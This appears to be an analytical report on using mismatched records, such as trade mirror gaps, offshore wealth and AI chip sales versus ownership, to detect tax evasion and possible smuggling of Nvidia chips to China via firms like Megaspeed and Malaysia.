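Tariff exemptions provide another check, because an importer who owes no tariff has less reason to cheat. The tax rate had a large effect on the gap for products without exemptions and almost none for fully exempt products. Fisman and Wei also compared changes in tax with changes in the gap between 1997 and 1998, which removes the effect of any product characteristics that stayed constant. The coefficient fell to 1.71 but remained statistically significant. An explanation that doesn't involve cheating would have to account for all of these patterns as well as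 the gap itself.

Companies sometimes misreport trade for reasons other than avoiding import taxes. VoxChina's *Faking Trade for Capital Control Evasion* notes that the gap between mainland and Hong Kong trade records fluctuates from month to month, whereas tax rates change much less often. It attributes the fluctuations to companies that fake trade to evade China's capital controls. In *Evasion Behaviors of Exporters and Importers*, Ferrantino, Liu and Wang (2012) found that Chinese exporters to the United States understated their sales to avoid Chinese VAT. When an exporter and an importer both understate the same shipment, the understatements partly cancel, which shrinks the gap between their records.

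Clark and Wong (2021), in *Did the U.S. Bilateral Goods Deficit With China Increase or Decrease*, studied two policy changes that altered traders' incentives to misreport. The United States raised tariffs on many Chinese goods from 2018, which gave American importers a reason to understate their purchases. China also began refunding more of the VAT on exports, which gave exporters less reason to understate their sales and gave some a reason to exaggerate them. Both changes should lower the ratio of recorded American imports to recorded Chinese exports. Compared with unaffected products, this ratio fell by about 17 percent for goods with new tariffs and 13 percent for goods with larger VAT refunds.

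For goods affected by both changes it fell by only 10 percent, which is hard to reconcile with two incentives working in the same direction. The comparison with other countries is more convincing. China's refunds apply to exports to every destination, and its records also shifted relative to those of its other trading partners. The American tariffs applied only to China, and America's records of trade with other countries showed no similar shift.

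Clark and Wong attribute $55 billion of the $88 billion change in the gap between American and Chinese figures to tariff evasion, $12 billion to the VAT changes and about $20 billion to other causes. Before 2018, the United States reported a trade deficit with China about $95 billion larger than the surplus China reported, partly because of re-exports through Hong Kong. The gap shrank after the new tariffs and reversed in 2020. Anyone who expected honest records to match would have thought the data were improving while evasion was increasing.

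### The dispute over misinvoicing totals

Some researchers use raw gaps to estimate total fraud. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) reports that in 2025 China recorded $112 billion more in exports to the United States than American customs recorded arriving. It suggests that as much as a quarter of these exports may have escaped the tariffs. High tariffs in 2025 make a lot of evasion plausible, but the estimate treats the entire gap as evasion, which assumes that honest records would match.

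Global Financial Integrity, a research group in Washington, has applied this reasoning to much of the world to study misinvoicing, the deliberate misstatement of a shipment's value, often to move money out of a country. According to tralac's *Illicit flows and trade misinvoicing*, the group used mismatches in official trade data to estimate that developing countries lose $800 billion a year this way. It still compares exports and imports for every pair of countries, most recently in *Trade Related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Europe 2013–2022* (2026).

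The Center for Global Development, another Washington research organisation, objects that discrepancies in trade statistics are not the same as customs fraud. A related study by the economist Léonce Ndikumana examined seven combinations of country and commodity, including copper from Zambia and gold from South Africa, and found substantial misinvoicing in all seven. The centre argued that the study treated ordinary trade patterns as evidence of fraud.

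A hypothetical copper shipment shows how this can happen. A Zambian mine sells $100 million of copper to a trading company in Switzerland and lists Switzerland as the destination on its export form, but the ship goes to China. Switzerland records no import, so $100 million of copper seems to have disappeared. China records $100 million of Zambian copper that Zambia never recorded sending there. An analyst who compares the records one pair of countries at a time finds two large discrepancies, even though everyone may have filled in their forms honestly. The discrepancies cancel if the analyst compares Zambia's total exports with the total imports from Zambia recorded by all other countries.

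Global Financial Integrity eventually accepted part of this criticism. It acknowledged, in a passage that the Center for Global Development quotes, that problems with recorded destinations made its bilateral estimates for Zambia and South Africa "of little practical use". For those two countries, it switched to comparisons with the world total. Cobham, Janský and Mareš (2021) accept that many case studies document trade mispricing, but describe Global Financial Integrity's estimates as not very reliable.

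The group's totals are not a reliable lower bound, although the group defends them as probably too low. In *Magnitudes versus Methodologies?*, it points out that when an importer and an exporter agree to put the same false value on an invoice, the two countries' records match and there is no gap. Such collusion is a serious limitation of every mirror method and does make the totals too low, but honest discrepancies also inflate them.

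### China's two trade surpluses

Two sets of records in the same country can also diverge. China's customs office and its State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE), which compiles the balance of payments, both publish a surplus for trade in goods. *China's Observation of Factoryless Goods Production and the Data Bridging Practices* (Yang, 2025), a presentation by a SAFE official, gives both series. They differed by $13 billion in 2020 and by $224 billion in 2024, when customs reported a surplus of $992 billion and SAFE reported $768 billion.

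Some of the difference is legitimate, because customs records goods when they cross the border and the balance of payments records them when they change owners. Suppose a foreign company pays a Chinese factory $60 for a phone and sells it for $100. If the customer is abroad, customs records an export of $100, but the balance of payments includes only the $60 that the factory received. If the customer is in China, the phone never crosses the border, so customs records nothing, while the balance of payments shows an export of $60 and an import of $100. In both cases the customs surplus is $40 higher than the balance of payments surplus. Yang uses Apple products as the example. According to rough calculations relayed by the economist Mark Wright, a related practice, processing in bonded zones, is about large enough to explain the whole difference.

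The sudden increase also coincided with a change in method. Before 2022, SAFE started from customs data and adjusted them. It now relies mainly on the financial records of more than 13,000 large companies and uses bank payments for smaller ones. Lavenant and Pluyaud point out that SAFE does not seem to have applied the new method to the years before 2021. They consider the method consistent with international rules, but the series before and after the change are not comparable.

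Ma and Wei (2026), in *The Chinese Current Account Imbalances*, offer a different explanation in which tax evasion is important, as it was in the Hong Kong study that Wei co-wrote. If importers understate purchases to avoid tariffs and exporters overstate sales to claim VAT refunds, the customs surplus is too high. The two surpluses become much closer after Ma and Wei adjust for this misreporting and for freight.

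In *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Peters and a co-author tested this explanation against the records of China's trading partners. If Chinese exporters were overstating their sales in customs declarations, those partners should have recorded smaller imports than the exports China recorded, and the mirror gap should have widened. Instead, the total gap across nine major partners fell from about $74 billion in 2018 to about $10 billion in 2024, staying between $10 billion and $17 billion from 2020 on. The difference between China's two surpluses opened up only from 2021, after the mirror gap had shrunk. Peters and the co-author conclude that the difference comes from how SAFE constructs its figure, not from what traders tell customs.

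The timing is good evidence against export fraud as the main cause of the increase, but the small mirror gap is weaker evidence. The United States is one of the nine partners, and Clark and Wong's work suggests that its gap with China shrank largely because tariff evasion offset an older difference in the other direction. The published test also concerns Chinese exports, so it does not show whether importers in China understated their purchases.

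Even if the test rules out customs fraud, the difference could come from the correct treatment of goods like the phone, or SAFE could be adjusting the goods figure to keep the errors in its accounts small. Peters and his co-author favour the second explanation because the difference fluctuates so much from quarter to quarter, but they acknowledge that mirror data do not demonstrate it. Outsiders cannot easily investigate further. To reduce the burden on companies, SAFE did not at first ask them to break down their trade by country or product. It has recently added country and some product breakdowns to the forms, but Yang says that the quality of these data remains a challenge and that SAFE needs more time to prepare comparisons with individual partners.

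### Securities with no recorded owner

The mirror method also applies to wealth. A bond or a share in an investment fund is an asset for its owner and a liability for the country that issued it. If statisticians recorded everything correctly, the world's cross-border assets and liabilities would be equal. In practice, they record more liabilities than assets. *The Missing Wealth of Nations* (Zucman, 2013) used the difference to estimate how much wealth households hold in tax havens.

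A typical case is a French saver who owns shares in a Luxembourg fund through a Swiss bank. Luxembourg records a liability because foreigners own shares in its fund. Switzerland correctly records nothing, since the shares don't belong to a Swiss resident. France should record an asset, but its statisticians collect data on households from French banks, and no French bank holds these shares. The result is a liability in one country with no matching asset anywhere. For the whole world:

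**Unrecorded securities = recorded liabilities − recorded assets**

At the end of 2008, recorded liabilities were about $40 trillion and recorded assets about $35.5 trillion, so securities worth $4.5 trillion had no identifiable owner. This was about 6 percent of households' net financial wealth worldwide. Tax havens also hold bank deposits. Zucman assumed these made up a quarter of offshore wealth, as in Switzerland, and this raised the total to $5.9 trillion, or 8 percent.

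To interpret the gap as household wealth in havens, Zucman had to assume that recorded liabilities are accurate and that statisticians correctly measure the securities that companies and governments own and those that households keep with banks at home. Neither assumption is exactly true. China, for example, did not publish how it divided its reserves between securities and bank deposits, which left an uncertainty of $100 billion to $200 billion. This is small compared with $4.5 trillion, but it would be a problem when estimating a much smaller sum.

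Zucman examined where the securities were missing, because he could not compare the gap with a range of tax rates, as had been possible for Hong Kong's exports. For 90 percent of countries, liabilities matched the assets that other countries reported. Luxembourg reported about $2 trillion in fund shares and other equities owned by foreigners, but the rest of the world reported owning only $1.1 trillion. Luxembourg, Ireland and the Cayman Islands together accounted for 48 percent of the missing wealth. Luxembourg and Ireland do not withhold tax on payments to foreign investors, so their funds are a natural choice for someone hiding an account from the tax office at home. Random statistical errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

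Swiss data provide an independent check on the estimate of missing wealth. Switzerland's central bank surveys the securities that foreigners keep in Swiss banks, which were worth about $1.5 trillion in 2008, a third of the global estimate. About two-thirds were equities and fund shares and one-third were bonds, the same proportions as in the missing wealth. In July 2005 Swiss banks began withholding tax on interest paid to EU residents, but not to companies in places like Panama. Between the end of 2004 and the end of 2005, Europeans' recorded share of one type of deposit fell by 10 percentage points and the share attributed to tax havens rose by 8, presumably because many Europeans had begun holding their accounts through shell companies.

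The evidence for the Cayman Islands is weaker. Most funds there are hedge funds and private equity funds, whose investors often buy shares directly rather than through a bank that would report the holdings. In 2011 an improved American survey found close to $500 billion in Cayman equities, three times as much as the year before. The survey had mainly improved its coverage of American companies' holdings, so part of the global gap had come from incomplete survey data rather than households' secret accounts.

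The world total also does not show who owns the missing wealth, so Zucman worked through scenarios. If eurozone residents owned about half of it, the eurozone would change from the world's second-largest net debtor to a net creditor. The evidence for a share of roughly this size comes from Swiss figures and surveys of wealth managers, not from the accounting identity.

Not all of this wealth is concealed from tax authorities. France's investment statistics miss a French saver's Swiss account even if the saver declares all the income from it, and Zucman had no data on how many savers declared theirs.

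## Counting AI chips from sale to owner

Zucman could estimate missing wealth because every security has an issuer that records it as a liability. AI chips have a similar record at the seller's end, since a handful of companies design most of them and those companies or their suppliers report their sales revenue. An analyst can therefore start from the number of chips sold and try to trace them to their owners. The records are fairly good near the seller and get worse with each resale and border crossing.

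### The stock identity

For a country, the full accounting identity is:

**Closing chips = opening chips + production + imports − exports − retirements − increase in unsold inventory**

Unsold inventory is the chips that manufacturers, server makers and dealers still hold. The identity subtracts any increase in this inventory because no customer has those chips yet. The table applies the identity to an invented country with no chip industry and shows how much analysts usually know about each term.

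| Term | Invented country | Usual state of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Opening chips | 200,000 | Estimated from earlier sales |
| Production | 0 | Estimated from designers' revenue and prices |
| Imports | 90,000 | Measured by customs, but conversion to chips is uncertain |
| Exports | 25,000 | Measured by customs, with the same problem |
| Retirements | 10,000 | Missing |
| Increase in unsold inventory | 15,000 | Known for some manufacturers in dollars, missing by country |
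| Closing chips | 240,000 | Rarely published |

An analyst who had only the opening stock and the trade figures would expect 265,000 chips. If the owners truthfully reported 240,000, the other 25,000 would appear to be missing, although 10,000 had been scrapped and 15,000 were in dealers' warehouses.

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's AI computing, does not subtract retired chips from its total. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains that retirements probably have little effect because sales have grown so fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years, and at that growth rate, chips more than three years old would make up only 1/2.5³, or about 6 percent, of all the capacity ever sold. The argument is weaker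 for a single country. If export controls had cut off a country's supply two years ago, older chips would be a much larger share of its stock, and ignoring retirements would create a large false residual.

The dollar value of inventory is also hard to convert into a number of chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of a recent quarter's sales. Companies normally value inventory at cost, so dividing that sum by a selling price would undercount the chips.

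For the whole world, imports and exports cancel, apart from chips in transit. Production minus the increase in unsold inventory equals sales, so the identity becomes:

**Closing chips = opening chips + sales − retirements**

This is why global estimates are easier to make than national ones. For a single owner, purchases replace production and imports, and resales replace exports. Chips the owner has bought but not unpacked belong in the closing stock, even though they aren't computing anything.

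### One sale, five countries

To turn global sales into national figures, an analyst must decide which country to count each sale in. Consider a hypothetical sale in which each step is ordinary. Nvidia sells 1,000 chips for $30 million to a server maker based in Taiwan. The server maker has the invoice sent to its office in Singapore and the chips sent to its factory in Mexico. It sells the finished servers to an American cloud company, which installs them in Malaysia.

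| Basis for assigning the sale | Country |
|---|---|
| Billing address | Singapore |
| Shipping address | Mexico |
| Headquarters of Nvidia's direct customer | Taiwan |
| Headquarters of the final customer | United States |
| Place of installation | Malaysia |

Only the place of installation is the host country. Sellers may not know it, especially when they sell through intermediaries.

A change in how a company assigns sales to countries can also look like a change in trade. If Nvidia reported identical sales by billing address one year and by direct customers' headquarters the next, $30 million of reported revenue would move from Singapore to Taiwan. An analyst who missed the footnote explaining the change might conclude that Singapore had stopped buying chips.

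A customer's headquarters can be a misleading guide to where demand for chips comes from. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 attributed around 20 percent of revenue to customers headquartered in Taiwan, many of which are presumably server makers. Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from these customers came from end customers based in the United States and Europe. Treating all of that data-centre revenue as Taiwanese demand would overstate the demand at least fourfold.

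The 76 percent relies on Nvidia's estimates of indirect customers' purchases, which its annual report says are based on purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. An end customer "based in" the United States may also run its servers somewhere else, as the cloud company in the example does. Nvidia's revenue by country is therefore poor evidence of where its chips are, although its worldwide revenue is good evidence of how many it has sold.

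### From revenue to chips

Chip companies rarely publish the number of chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the revenue that the company reports each quarter from data-centre computing, which excludes networking equipment. It assumes that 95 to 99 percent of this comes from hardware and divides it among chip models, mostly using executives' comments to investors. Then:

**Chips sold = revenue from a model ÷ average price per chip**

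The price is the weakest part of an estimate that divides revenue by price per chip, because buyers negotiate discounts and some of the revenue comes from complete servers. Epoch AI's reading of Nvidia's accounts implies that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, brought in about $126 billion outside China through October 2025. That is equivalent to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

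In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed the company's cumulative chip sales outside China, which can be used to check estimates. He put them at 4 million Hopper chips and the equivalent of 3 million chips from the next generation, Blackwell.

| Generation, through October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Huang's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
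| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The totals agree closely, partly because the two errors cancel. They cancel less in computing capacity, because Blackwell chips are faster. Epoch AI counts one Blackwell chip as roughly 2.5 H100e in its estimate for a data centre in Texas, and at that ratio the model's estimate of computing capacity is about 7 percent too low. The Hopper comparison is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI took Huang's disclosure into account when it chose Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025.

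Other designers disclose less. Google designs its own AI chips (TPUs) and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements, and the chip price from production costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one disclosure of sales volume, along with evidence from large data centres. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. The top of most of its 90 percent intervals is about double the bottom.

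These are also estimates of deliveries. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips may not start running in a data centre until weeks or months later. If sales are growing, comparing a quarter's sales with the data centres working in that quarter would always show missing chips.

### From chips to owners

Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners. The largest owners are five American companies known as *hyperscalers*: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from such companies, but the category varies. "Large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50 percent in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and "hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over 50 percent in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Epoch AI concludes that the first group excluded Meta and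 the second included it, which means that the five companies' combined share fell even though the two percentages are similar.

Epoch AI divides the total among the five companies by starting with financial analysts' estimates and adjusting them to fit Nvidia's statements and each company's investment spending. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller proportion of its investment on Nvidia products. That seemed unlikely during a rapid AI expansion, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13 percent. It puts Microsoft at 21 percent, Amazon and Google at about 9 percent each, and Oracle at 7 to 8 percent.

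A further adjustment is needed because hyperscalers pay less per chip, so their share of chips exceeds their share of revenue. If they account for a share *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, the correction is:

**Chips per dollar relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

If hyperscalers buy half of all chips at a 10 percent discount, the average chip sells for 95 percent of full price, while hyperscalers pay 90 percent. A hyperscaler's share of the chips is then its share of the revenue multiplied by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a hyperscaler with 20 percent of the revenue would have about 21 percent of the chips. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the revenue shares.

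CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, publishes figures that allow a different method, which is to estimate the number of chips from power capacity. It reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. It therefore added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip, including the rest of the server equipment. For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed its capacity of 850 megawatts but not its chip count, so Epoch AI calculated the count from that capacity, using estimates of the power that newer chips need.

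The result was about 497,000 working chips, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 758,000 to 805,000. At typical rental prices, that many chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. A second check, based on the ratio of computing to power at the Texas data centre, gives 734,000 H100e. Epoch AI considers this consistent with its estimate, but the figure falls below the interval, which suggests that the interval is too narrow. Even so, an owner's published figures can reduce the error to several percent, far less than the error in most estimates based on sales.

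Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner rather than by user, so chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. It also uses "owner" loosely, assigning some data centres to a single company even though outside investors own part of them.

### The global total and "Other"

Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that the world's AI computing power was around 20 million H100e. The total must now be considerably higher, since Broadcom's TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

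The detailed ownership figures go up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the total by then, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million, according to an Epoch AI estimate relayed by the newsletter *Weekly*. The table combines these rounded figures, and the last row is this report's own subtraction.

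| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 |
| Chinese companies, official purchases only | 1.16 |
| CoreWeave, working chips | 0.78 |
| xAI, the AI developer now owned by SpaceX | 0.55 |
| Everyone else | 3.3 |
| World | About 20 |

The remaining 3.3 million H100e, about a sixth of the total, roughly match the category that Epoch AI calls "Other". Nobody has asked the owners in "Other" to declare their chips, so there is no declaration for the total to contradict. "Other" is therefore not a residual of the kind that Zucman studied, even though it could supply many large training runs and might attract someone looking for hidden computing.

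Many of these owners are fairly well known. Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific institutions such as the American national laboratories. It also lists "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing projects supported by governments outside the United States. These made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although private companies seem to own most of them. Epoch AI also puts Tesla in "Other", only to keep its charts simple, although Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training.

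The remainder, "everyone else", also includes any errors in the other owners' figures. If the hyperscalers' share were 76 percent instead of 71, the remainder would shrink by 1 million H100e, almost a third. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. That 1.4 million range is larger than the official holdings of all Chinese companies together. Such intervals can't simply be added up, because an error in Nvidia's total sales affects the estimates for all its customers in the same direction. The companies' shares can therefore be more certain than the numbers of chips they own.

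Some smuggled chips are probably in "Other". Nvidia's records would show them as sales to the first buyer, and Epoch AI says most smuggling seems to pass through server makers and small Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates smuggling separately because the size of "Other" doesn't depend on whether its owners got their chips legally.

Shares of computing capacity by owner also differ from shares by location. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had gone since 2022. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the computing capacity went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese companies officially held just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025. The two figures for China come from different methods and dates, so the gap between them is not an estimate of smuggling.

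### Megaspeed's missing chips

For a single company, an analyst may be able to compare purchases with a physical count. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to customers including the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Such rentals are generally legal under American export controls if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China, but it is illegal to send the same restricted chips to China without a licence.

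Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, relays a Bloomberg investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 through November 2025. They were worth at least $4.6 billion. In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the American government's request and found about 86,000 of them:

**136,000 imported − 86,000 found = 50,000 unaccounted for**

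The missing chips would be worth about $1.7 billion at the average import value. American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China, but the company categorically denies smuggling.

Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Huang made the stronger claim that Nvidia had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the additional warehouses. If "substantially" meant 98 percent, about 2,700 chips would still be missing. At the Commission's assumed rate, that many H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in less than 90 days.

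It is unclear what fell short by 50,000, because two sources describe the gap differently. Grunewald describes chips that auditors could not find, which may have gone to another country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, cites Bloomberg as reporting that Nvidia gave American officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. In that case, the chips may be exactly where they should be, and the only problem may be an incomplete list of sales.

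Even if the auditors did fail to find 50,000 chips, several things could explain the gap. The table lists possible explanations based on the identity, not findings about Megaspeed.

| Possible explanation | Part of the identity affected | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in unvisited warehouses or unopened boxes | Closing stock, which the count understated | A new count by serial number |
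| Sale to another local company | Resales | Invoices and the buyer's own count |
| Lawful shipment to a third country | Exports | Customs records at both ends |
| Replacement of faulty chips | Retirements | Nvidia's repair records |
| Smuggling to China | Undeclared exports | Chips in China with matching serial numbers |

Some chips may still be in unopened boxes after they are sold. In December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that some equipment was still boxed and awaiting installation. Huang also said that Nvidia's lawyer had halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. The apparent refusal is more suspicious than the boxes themselves, since a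 company with nothing to hide could have resolved the question by opening them, but Megaspeed could also have had an ordinary reason to refuse, such as a customer's confidentiality.

Late arrivals could explain part of the gap. Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 GB300s, a newer Nvidia model, into Malaysia in November 2025, according to trade records that Stanciuc cites. Their declared value was about $787 million, or about $45,000 each, which is within Epoch AI's price range for that model, so the record is at least plausible. If the 136,000 includes these chips but they arrived after the auditors' visits, they would account for about a third of the missing 50,000. It is unclear how Megaspeed got them, because Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025.

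Other evidence suggests a more serious problem. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy. At the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had been found at data centres in Shanghai. Serial numbers from those sites would be much stronger evidence of smuggling than the residual, but they would cover only the chips investigators had identified.

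The number of smuggled chips could be zero if Nvidia's later account is right. It could also exceed 50,000, because Megaspeed may have imported more than the 136,000 chips in the records. The unexplained 50,000 still justified a closer inspection and gave investigators a rough count of the chips to account for.

In November 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count that outsiders could check against Nvidia's serial numbers might establish where the chips are, but not who has been using them. Even if all 136,000 were in Southeast Asia, Chinese developers could have been renting them.

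## Comparing exporters' and importers' records of AI servers

Nvidia's auditors knew whose chips to count at Megaspeed. Without a particular company to examine, an analyst who wants to know whether chips are leaving a country has to start from customs data, which have no separate category for AI chips.

### Customs codes for AI hardware

The Harmonized System classifies computers by form and function, not by chip speed. The same Nvidia chip can fall under different codes depending on what it is attached to when it crosses the border.

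| Form of the hardware | Code | What else the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete server | 8471.50, processing units | Ordinary web and office servers |
| Accelerator card or board | 8473.30, parts of computers | Computer cases, circuit boards, gaming graphics cards |
| Bare chip | 8542.31, processors and controllers | Processors for phones, cars and laptops |

Nvidia classifies its AI servers under trade code 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Other companies may classify theirs differently. In April 2025, Lennart Heim, a computing and AI policy researcher, said that Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under 8471.80, the code for miscellaneous computer units, looked like AI chips.

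Hardware can also change codes between import and export. If a Malaysian factory imports boards and exports them inside finished servers, the imports are recorded under 8473.30 and the exports under 8471.50. An analyst who applied the stock identity to a single code would find parts that were imported but apparently never exported, or servers that were exported but apparently never imported or built.

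Countries may add digits to trade codes to create finer categories, but they share only the first six. If Malaysia introduced an eight-digit code for AI servers, China's data would have no matching category. Some public data are even less detailed. Tom's Hardware notes that Taiwan's trade website stops at the four-digit heading 8471, which combines AI servers with laptops and tablets. Six-digit data would exclude laptops, which have their own code, but would still combine AI servers with ordinary ones.

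### Unit values and weights

Customs offices often record the number of units and their weight as well as their value, and this helps to narrow the category. If a code contains only ordinary servers and AI servers, then:

**AI share of units = (average value − ordinary price) ÷ (AI server price − ordinary price)**

Suppose a country imports 11,000 servers worth $360 million, an average of about $32,700 each (all figures are illustrative). If an ordinary server costs $8,000 and an AI server $280,000, then 1,000 of the servers, or about 9 percent, are AI servers. If an AI server costs $350,000 instead, the estimate falls to about 800.

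Real prices vary by much more than that. The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026) reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $3 million in China, more than double the American price. If the exporter declares the ordinary price and the importer declares what it paid, the two countries' values will differ even though both recorded the same server.

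Comparing numbers of units avoids this problem but creates another, because a rack with 72 chips might count as one machine or as many. Weight is less ambiguous because it doesn't depend on how many units the exporter lists. *27 November 2026*, from the news digest seldon.report (2026), puts Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 rack at about 1,500 kilograms.

An unusual unit value can also flag a single shipment. The same digest describes $11 million of "storage chassis" sent from Malaysia to Pudong, in Shanghai, under code 8471.50 at $264,108 per unit. Eight of Megaspeed's chips, at their average import value, would cost about $271,000, so the price fits an AI server well. It would be very high for an empty enclosure, although a large storage system can also be expensive. The price is a good reason to look for the invoice, but it doesn't establish what was shipped.

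### China's imports from Malaysia

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, November 2026) compares China's and Malaysia's trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, leaving a mirror gap of $3.2 billion.

The gap would equal roughly 95,000 chips at about $34,000 each, the average import value of Megaspeed's chips, or about 71,000 at $45,000 each, the value declared for the GB300s that Megaspeed brought into Malaysia. Both estimates assume that all the missing servers are AI servers and that China's figures do not include a grey-market premium.

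Juniewicz says that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling, meaning that smuggling would produce a gap like this one, but other causes might too. A sixfold gap is not unusual compared with Fisman and Wei's Hong Kong data, in which sevenfold differences were common for single products. However, many of those products were probably traded in small amounts, where a single misfiled shipment can change the ratio. Random errors are much less likely to add up to $3.2 billion over two years.

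Systematic differences could add up to that much. The most important is that China is supposed to attribute imports to the country that made them, whereas exporters record where they believe the goods are going. Suppose a factory in Malaysia assembles a server and sells it to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it to a customer in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Singapore, and China records an import from Malaysia. If this is common, the missing servers are in Malaysia's export data under another destination, as with the Zambian copper that a Swiss trader sent to China. An analyst could check by comparing Malaysia's total server exports with the total server imports that all countries record from Malaysia.

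The origin rule also complicates the smuggling explanation, because a server assembled in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in China's data as an import from Taiwan. It would be part of the $3.8 billion only if the importer or a customs officer treated Malaysia as the origin. That is quite possible, since Chinese customs used to make the same mistake with Taiwanese goods that came through Hong Kong. The gap could therefore exclude smuggled servers whose origin the importer declared correctly.

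Goods in transit are another possible cause. Statistical offices normally leave out goods that only pass through a country, so a server transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur may never enter Malaysia's trade figures. If China attributes the server to Malaysia, the two countries' figures will differ even though Malaysia's published data contain nothing false. This doesn't rule out smuggling, because a server in transit can still be on its way to a forbidden buyer.

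The two countries may also classify the same machine differently. If Malaysia counts some servers as parts, its recorded exports will be too low for servers and too high for parts, so adding the two codes together would shrink the gap. Even an exact measure of the gap in server trade would not show how many of the servers contained restricted chips.

### Whether Chinese importers report honestly

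Fisman and Wei trusted the exporter's records because the importer owed the tax. For AI servers, the incentives are roughly reversed. American rules restrict re-exporting advanced Nvidia chips from Malaysia to China, so the exporter has a reason to hide the shipment, while the importer's own customs office does not enforce those rules. The estimate therefore depends on Chinese importers declaring servers more or less truthfully, whatever the exporters do.

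Some Chinese organisations appear not to hide restricted AI hardware from their own authorities. According to seldon.report's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, documents filed with Chinese regulators show that a Shanghai company pledged a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The company would be unlikely to have listed the rack in a regulatory filing if it expected trouble from the Chinese authorities. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese government records showing that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

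But the buyers were not completely open. C4ADS says the chips came bundled inside much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. Importers may want to protect their suppliers from American investigators, who can also read Chinese trade statistics. Importers pay value-added tax too, which gives them a reason to understate what a server cost. Underreporting for either reason would lower China's import figure and make the gap smaller than the true quantity of undeclared exports.

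The desire to get money past China's capital controls works in the opposite direction. A company can do this by overstating what it paid for imports, which would inflate China's figure and the gap. Comparing units as well as values would help, since an overstated price doesn't change the number of servers.

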